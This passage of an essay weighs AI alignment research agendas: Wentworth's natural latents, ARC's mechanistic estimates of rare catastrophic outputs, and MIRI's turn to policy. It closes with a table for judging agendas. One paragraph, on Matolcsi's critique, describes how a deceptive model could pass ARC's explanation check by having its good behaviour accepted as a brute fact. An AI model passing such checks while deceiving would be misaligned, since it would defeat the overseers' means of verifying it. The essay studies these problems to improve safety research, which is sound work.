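Suppose a second observer explains the same flips with a different variable $B$, perhaps one inside a neural network, and that $B$ accounts for the whole connection between the two halves. Once $B$ is fixed, the halves are independent, and so are the readings of the coin taken from $X_1$ and from $X_2$. But these two readings always agree, and independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. So $B$ must determine which coin it was, and the first observer's concept can be translated into the second's. *Natural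 Latents* also proves the converse, that no weaker conditions guarantee such a translation.

Wentworth's measure of success is a very long way from being met. He wants to understand agency and abstraction well enough to read an AI system's internal concepts reliably, find one that would make a good goal, and point the system's own search at it. Meanwhile, he checks his mathematics against ordinary physical systems. He has not named a result or a date that would make him stop. *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* recounts a conversation in which he said that natural abstraction was not yet a good paradigm but would probably lead to a better one, and guessed that the right one was "maybe 3" paradigms away.

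By the end of 2025 the agenda had produced a result about which information survives over long distances, the later translation theorem, and some ways of using natural latents to divide a system into parts or group similar things. Wentworth called natural latents a major foothold and said he was looking for the next one. He did not yet know how minds represent natural latents or how to derive the laws that connect them, such as the gas laws.

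Outsiders seem to have examined the idea more than they have used it. Adragna, a research fellow at the agent foundations group Dovetail, pointed out that a set of data may contain far too many natural latents. Any group of dogs has something in common, and 20 dogs form more than a million groups of two or more. The theorem doesn't determine which of these common features an AI system will learn.

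A reader of Wentworth's 2025 update raised a more serious problem for alignment, which is that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds work. If so, an AI system with a different kind of mind might never form them. The argument about gases doesn't help, because nobody has shown that the concept of love follows from the physical world as the concept of energy does. The reader also complained that Wentworth had jumped from a few examples to a general theory. Wentworth has answered similar complaints about the shortage of experiments by saying that he runs them when he expects to learn something from them, and that the unsettled details are the ones where it is hardest to tell what an experiment measures. That answer is reasonable for a year or two, but an agenda's proponents could keep giving it indefinitely.

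### Heuristic explanations

ARC, which posed the problem of the diamond in the vault, now works on the narrower question of how to estimate how often an AI system produces catastrophic outputs, given a program that labels each output as catastrophic or harmless. Running the system on random inputs and counting the catastrophes is impractical if they are extremely rare. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent failures, each with a chance of one in a million. Counting catastrophes directly would take about $10^{18}$ runs. Someone who knew about the three-part structure could estimate the probability of each failure separately, with about three million runs altogether, and multiply the results.

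ARC used to call an account of such structure a "heuristic explanation", and now mostly uses the term "mechanistic estimates". These estimates are deduced from the network's weights, without assuming that unseen cases resemble the ones already checked. ARC doesn't expect people to be able to read the explanations, which could be as large as the network.

For a long time ARC had no way to tell whether an estimate was good enough. It now compares estimates with random sampling. If a network's output has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $N$ random runs has a mean squared error of $\sigma^2/N$. ARC conjectures that, with a suitable explanation, a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well with the same amount of computing. The first version of the conjecture allowed the "explanation" to just contain the answer, so ARC now requires one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions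 about the same network. "Mechanistic" still has no formal definition, but anyone can check whether a particular method beats sampling.

ARC's method has beaten sampling on untrained networks with random weights. According to *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, it needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did in some tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each. It often took longer to run, because nobody had optimised the code. The method also gets worse as networks get deeper, and real AI systems are deep and trained.

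Trained networks have been much harder. ARC's *AlgZoo* includes some that find the second-largest number in a list. ARC explained one with 10 parameters well enough to predict its error rate, about 1 in 13,000, with a handful of calculations. It more or less understands another with 32 parameters, but has failed with one that has 432, far fewer than the billions or more in large language models. Its researchers worked out what some of the 432-parameter network's units do and used the idea to build a more accurate network by hand. They still can't predict the original's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does, and would consider doing so a major breakthrough.

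Other people have started working on ARC's problem, partly because ARC is paying them. In 2026 ARC and the platform AIcrowd launched a contest to improve on ARC's method for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes. A winning entry is weaker evidence of usefulness than a method someone adopts for their own purposes. ARC's standard may spread further. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, written by an outsider, welcomes it as a clear goal for interpretability, which had previously relied on phrases such as "complete reverse-engineering".

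Christiano, who returned to run ARC in 2026, describes the agenda in *Returning to ARC* as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has an explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network was, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time, and estimates that its work will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about 2%, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If all of that benefit came from complete success, success would have to cut the risk by a fifth. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months. These estimates very closely fit Peirce's case for a long shot, although they are guesses by an enthusiast for the agenda.

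The most detailed criticism comes from David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025 and left sceptical. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* he argues that some facts about a language model have no deeper explanation. For example, a model learns that "Obama" often follows "Barack" because people write that way. But if an explanation can accept this as a brute fact, it might also accept "the model behaves well when asked" as one, and a deceptive model would pass. One ARC researcher replied that a general theory of such explanations would be useful even without the full plan, but later conceded that no realistic application could avoid Matolcsi's question.

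In a bolder reply in 2026, Christiano said that ARC now intends to explain everything that happens inside the computation and to accept brute facts only about the data. ARC prefers these facts to be simple, and "the model behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. Trying to explain the whole computation makes the agenda harder to complete but easier to refute, since ARC can no longer excuse a failure by calling something inexplicable. Christiano acknowledged that separating facts about the data from facts about the model still needs work. The 432-parameter network is a good first test because ARC can't blame a failure on messy human data. ARC's Mike Winer writes that his colleagues do not fully understand a single non-trivial problem about finding structure in a network, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

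### When MIRI stopped

MIRI, which did much of the early work on agent foundations, is the best-known case of a group that gave up an agenda. At the end of 2020, its leaders said that the confidential research they had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. It thought alignment research was progressing far too slowly compared with AI capabilities and was very unlikely to succeed in time, so it would argue for an international halt to developing the most advanced AI. Later that year, MIRI and its agent foundations team parted ways.

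These reasons are mostly about the time available. MIRI did not say that logical induction was a mistake or that "What is an agent?" was a bad question. In the formula above, $p$ fell because the deadline moved closer, and policy work came to look like a better use of the same money. The decision is therefore weak evidence about whether the ideas were sound. If governments halted AI development for twenty years, the same research might be worth pursuing again.

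Christiano also worries about time, but he concludes that people would need an approach worked out before a delay began. He expects that a delay would probably last months or years, and that people would spend much of it dealing with emergencies. MIRI and Christiano disagree about how long a halt could last and how much theorists could do before it, and no result about agents or neural networks would resolve that disagreement.

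### Questions to ask of an agenda

Some of the questions that matter have answers an outsider can check, while others depend on the judgement of whoever is choosing.

| Question | Evidence or judgement? |
|---|---|
| Have the researchers said which result, by which date, would make them stop? | Evidence: people can compare the results with what they wrote |
| Does the method work on the smallest case that isn't trivial? | Evidence |
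| Has anyone used the results for a purpose of their own? | Evidence, but a young agenda may not have had time |
| What would people learn if the main assumption were false? | Mostly judgement |
| Is the agenda likely to lead to better lines of research? | Judgement |
| What would one more researcher add? | Judgement, though people can count who already works on it |
| How much would success reduce the danger, and is there time? | Judgement |

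The question about better lines of research comes from *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?*, whose author is unsure that anyone can answer it accurately. A commenter there suggests that researchers also ask a version of it about their own work, which is whether the work's value depends on their being right about several things or whether much of it comes from finding out where they are wrong. ARC's agenda does better than Wentworth's on the first two rows of the table, partly because ARC chose a narrower problem. Someone who thinks ARC chose the wrong problem could reasonably prefer Wentworth's agenda.

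Researchers can make some of these judgements testable by writing them down as forecasts. For example, Christiano estimated how soon ARC might discover that it has failed. By the end of 2027, people should be able to see whether ARC has explained the 432-parameter network, changed its plan, or found a reason to wait longer.
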